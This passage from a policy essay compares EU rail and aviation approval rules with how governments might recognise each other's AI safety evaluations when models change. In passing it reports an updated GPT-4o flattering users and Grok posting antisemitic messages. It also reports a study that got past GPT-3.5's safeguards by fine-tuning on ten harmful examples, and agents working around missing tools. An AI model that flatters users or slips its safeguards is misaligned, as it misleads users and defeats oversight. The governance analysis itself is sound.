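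A small country can test well, as Malta's early success with drug inspections shows. A small institute could specialise. Kenya's institute, for example, is much better placed than London's to judge whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, and larger countries with Kiswahili speakers could use its results. Under an agreement on test data, Kenya could exchange those results for the results of cyber tests it can't run.

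## Keeping recognition valid when models change or fail

Suppose Kenya accepts the result of a British test of a model's hacking ability under an agreement on test data. That result could be out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Rail authorities have a slower version of this problem. A locomotive may run for 40 years, and in that time its owner will replace the radio, correct the software and perhaps raise the top speed. The EU has detailed rules on which changes need a new approval.

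### When a changed train needs a new authorisation

An authority can judge a change only if it has a record of what it approved. For each type of train, the record lists the basic design characteristics that identify it, such as top speed, braking distance and electrical supply. The company that holds the authorisation must also keep the technical file accurate and trace every change, which is called configuration management. Under ERA's guidelines, the company should do this for as long as the type exists, and should tell the notified body about changes that affect compliance. Each train's keeper is responsible for tracking changes to that train.

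Under the European Commission's authorisation regulation, the company puts each change into one of four categories:

| Effect of the change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The train still matches its technical file | A seat cover from a new supplier, made to the approved drawing | Nothing |
| The train no longer matches the file, but its basic design characteristics stay the same | A software correction | Arrange any new checks and update the file |
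| A basic design characteristic changes within set limits | The minimum wheel diameter changes by more than 10 mm | Register a new version |
| The change exceeds the limits, may make the train less safe, or is one for which the common specifications require a new authorisation | The top speed rises by more than 15 km/h | Apply for a new authorisation, as a variant or a new type |

A version needs only an entry in the public register, while a variant needs an authority's approval. Trains altered to match a version can run before its entry appears. The company chooses the category but may have to defend its choice later. The European Union Agency for Railways (2023) can withdraw a version from the register if an applicant who wants to sell trains built to that version can't justify the category.

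Changes are added up from the last authorisation, so a manufacturer that raises the top speed by 10 km/h this year and another 10 km/h next year exceeds the 15 km/h limit. When a new authorisation is needed, ERA and the national authorities examine only the changed parts and their effects on the rest of the train.

The rules are stricter when someone other than the holder of the type authorisation makes the change. If a railway modifies trains whose authorisation belongs to the manufacturer, it must notify the authority of most smaller changes too. The authority then has four months to demand an application if it thinks the railway put the change in the wrong category.

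The safety test causes the most argument. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2016 directive, a train needs a new authorisation if the work "may" adversely affect its overall safety level. CER says this makes every change unpredictable, and wants a new authorisation only when a change makes the train less safe. UNIFE complains that people in the industry disagree about what "overall safety level" means. Both have a point, but under CER's wording a company would have to know the effect of a change before deciding whether anyone else should check it. The EU has a better solution for some safety functions. An independent assessor compares the train's safety before and after the change, and the company must apply for a new authorisation if the result is unclear.

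### One radio change, 132 applications

Rail's rules work less well when many types of train need the same change. In France, the owners of thousands of vehicles needed to convert dual-mode radios to use only GSM-R, the digital railway radio system. The vehicles belonged to 132 types. CER reports that these fell into twelve groups, so notified bodies did twelve assessments instead of 132. But ERA's portal couldn't handle an application covering several types, so the project still needed 132 applications.

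Railways will soon have to install GSM-R's successor in about 40,000 vehicles. ERA is developing a "standard retrofit package", a set of documents that covers one change and could be reused for many vehicle types.

AI developers could have this problem on a larger scale, because one update to a model can reach thousands of customers' products on the same day. A recognition scheme should therefore accept one assessment and one notice for the update, and group the products by how they use the model. Somebody would have to justify the groups, because the update might affect a hospital's chatbot and a bank's coding agent quite differently even if both run on the same model.

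Urgent repairs need a faster route. CER argues that a bug fix only brings a train to the state the authority expected when approving it. In its *Annex to the Expert Guidance* (2026), UNIFE expects that security updates generally won't count as "substantial modifications" under the Cyber Resilience Act, although companies must still classify them separately under the rail rules. An AI developer that finds a way past its safeguards should likewise be able to fix the problem the same day and notify the authorities afterwards. It should then rerun a few tests, since a hurried fix can break something else.

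### Which AI results survive a change

For an AI model, the matching question would be: could this change have altered an earlier result enough to change the decision of an authority that relied on it? Different changes would affect the result of the invented British hacking test, and others in the same report, in different ways:

| Change | What an authority could still rely on | What needs testing again |
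|---|---|---|
| New weights | Very little, except as a guide to where to look | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| New system prompt | Most capability results | Tendencies and refusals |
| Added tools | Tests of knowledge that used no tools | Tasks in which the new tools could help |
| Weaker filter | Capability results with the filter off | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
| Further training by a customer | Capability results, as a rough guide | Safeguards, and skills related to the new training |
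| New country or language | Capability results in the original language | Safeguards in the new language |

When a model's weights are updated, its name is a poor guide to how much it has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days, although its test results before release had looked good. An authority could begin by rerunning a sample of the questions from the earlier evaluation, but the sample should include tasks the old model failed, because a more capable model may perform differently only on those.

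A new system prompt can change a model's ordinary behaviour a great deal. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. The company blamed instructions it had added outside the underlying model, which a safety test of the weights alone would have missed. A new prompt matters less for a test of maximum capability, since good testers have already looked for the prompt that brings out the best performance.

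The effect of changing an agent's tools is harder to judge in advance. In the 2025 joint exercise, agents usually found a way around a missing tool, so adding a second way to run programs may change little. But giving an agent its first access to email or the internet could let it cause harm that was impossible in the earlier test, so the earlier score would cover only part of what the agent could do.

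A weaker filter wouldn't change the British hacking result, because the testers had switched the safeguards off. But if the AI Office had tolerated six successes in ten because a strong filter stood between the model and its users, it would have to reconsider that decision, even though it could keep the result.

Further training by a customer can cheaply do serious damage to a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a customer as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold keeps small businesses from taking on a large developer's duties,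 but it is a bad test of whether old safety results still apply. In rail, a company that redesigns another company's train becomes the applicant for a new type, which at least makes clear who must supply the evidence.

Deploying a model in a new country or language is like extending a train's area of use, so only the local differences need checking. Local testers should check both the safeguards and how well the model works in their language, because the agent that looked safer in Farsi may only have been worse at following instructions.

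### A five-month approval

ERA usually takes five months to authorise a train. That could be too slow for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Over five months, the increase would be:

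2^(5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.6 times

If the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks when a developer applied for approval, and their time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best models could complete tasks of about 71 hours by the end of a five-month approval. A procedure that took a year, like the quickest of the train upgrades in CER's survey, would span a tenfold increase. If the doubling time were five months instead, the time horizon would still double during the five-month approval.

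The model in the application would stay the same while it waited, but its developer would probably have a better one ready and would have to choose between releasing the old model and starting again. The authority's tests might also be too easy for the next application. The figure shows why timing matters but doesn't measure risk, since METR's tasks are mostly about software and a model that can work 2.6 times as long isn't necessarily 2.6 times as dangerous.

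To keep the increase below 25%, an authority would have to finish in about five weeks (3.6 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 1.2 months). That is probably too short to design and run a new hacking evaluation, but long enough to read another country's logs and check a sample. In one respect, then, recognition is more useful for AI than for rail, because a second full assessment might finish after the model had been replaced.

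Authorities could save more time by agreeing on changes in advance. The American FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could agree with authorities that it may update a model without a new full evaluation if the score on a fixed set of tests stays within a certain range. As with train speeds, the range should be set relative to the last full evaluation, or a series of small updates could add up to a large change that nobody examined.

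### A model, a process or a safety case

If recognition attaches to a model, it is clear what the evaluators tested, because the developer can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash and list the system prompt, tools and filters. But this recognition could lapse with every update, and authorities would then spend much of their time deciding whether to renew it.

Attaching recognition to the developer's process would reduce that work. CER proposes a similar approach for rail, in which an accredited organisation could approve its own changes up to a certain size and outside auditors would visit periodically. CER says aviation has done this successfully for decades. An AI developer with a good record could likewise be allowed to approve its own minor updates.

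But outsiders may not see enough of the process to judge it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Even those who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. A foreign authority would have to trust METR's conclusions while seeing less than half of the most useful evidence behind them.

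A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases would help when a model is updated because they connect each claim to the tests that support it. If the developer replaces a filter that the case depends on, an authority can see which part of the argument is no longer supported.

The weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually set out to show that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was already safe. A safety case also includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which another country may not share.

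The safest arrangement would be to recognise results for a particular model and configuration, and use the safety case to decide which results still hold after an update. A developer that passes a process audit could have small changes handled more quickly, but its model would still have to be tested.

### Expiry, notice and the right to suspend

European train authorisations don't usually have an expiry date. The European Commission's regulation allows time-limited conditions mainly when the manufacturer can't fully prove compliance beforehand, or when the rules call for an estimate. The authority can then require evidence from real use, within a set period, that the estimate was right. Time-limited conditions would have to be the norm for AI, because tests before release rarely prove how a model will behave with millions of users.

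Different kinds of results should expire after different periods. Once a test shows that a model can take over a network, that result holds for as long as people can run the model, but a model that fails the test may succeed later with a better prompt or better tools. Results about safeguards may last the shortest time, because attackers keep trying new methods. A scheme might let safeguard results expire after three months and findings that a model lacks a capability after six, or sooner if the developer makes a relevant change. These periods are a guess, and authorities should adjust them once they know how often repeat tests give different results.

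When a model changes, the developer should notify every authority that relies on its evaluation result, state what changed, and explain why the old evidence still applies. Rail's four-month period for objections would be too long for a model that might have a successor by then. Ten working days would be more realistic, though security fixes should be able to take effect immediately.

Incident reports need to go to authorities as well as developers. Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, a national authority that finds a train type unsafe must tell ERA and the other authorities concerned, including any still considering an application for the same type. If ERA revokes an approval, it and the national authorities must make sure other railways using the type know, and those railways must check their trains for the same fault. For AI, a shared report should name the exact version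 and configuration and explain how to reproduce the problem. The American state laws and the EU's Code set different reporting deadlines, so a recognition agreement would need its own deadline for passing reports between governments.

The directive gives railways the first chance to correct a fault. If they don't succeed and the risk is serious, a national authority can impose temporary measures, and either it or ERA can suspend the train type's approval. The body that issued the approval can revoke it permanently only with proof that the train already failed to meet an essential requirement when it was authorised, and it must give its reasons. The company then has a month to request a review, which puts the revocation on hold, and the authority has a month to respond.

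Suspending recognition of an AI test is milder than banning the model. The AI Office could stop relying on a British report and run its own test while customers kept using the model. This should make authorities more willing to suspend recognition early. If the model itself were dangerous, the Office would have to use its enforcement powers, and even those couldn't recall open weights that people had already downloaded.

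An authority that suspends recognition should give its reasons to the original testers as well as the developer. Otherwise the testers can't correct their method, and other countries can't tell whether to stop using the result too. An agreed procedure also protects the suspension from challenge, as the Swiss transport office found when it lost in court over the wagon rules it introduced after the Gotthard derailment.

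### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities had a recognition agreement with most of these safeguards when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a design it first approved in 1967. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then accepted the aircraft, relying on much of the FAA's work under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011.

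Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the certification documents Boeing gave the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Each authority that relied on the American approval therefore relied on an incomplete evaluation.

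Faulty sensor readings triggered the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It sent airlines instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the estimate became public only in December 2019. A recognition agreement for AI should require authorities to share this kind of analysis with their partners immediately, even when they believe a temporary fix is enough.

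EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and wanted to review other safety-critical parts of the aircraft as well as MCAS. Its engineers examined the wider flight-control system and how pilots would cope with several alarms at once, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft. EASA let crews disable a distracting false alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not done, and temporarily barred autopilot use for one kind of precision landing. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later.

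The agreement remained in force, and European authorities still accept American approvals of many parts, repairs and minor design changes without their own technical review. But EASA announced that it would examine American projects more closely and make more of its own safety assessments. For the most critical systems, it began using the evidence to reach its own conclusions instead of largely accepting the FAA's.

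An AI agreement should also let a regulator rely less on its partner's tests in one area while still accepting them in others. If a British hacking test missed something serious, the AI Office could keep accepting British measurements of chemistry knowledge but demand the full logs of every hacking test or repeat some of them. EASA could respond as it did because it had its own engineers and test pilots. A country without them could ground the aircraft, but had to depend on someone else's judgement about when to let it fly again.
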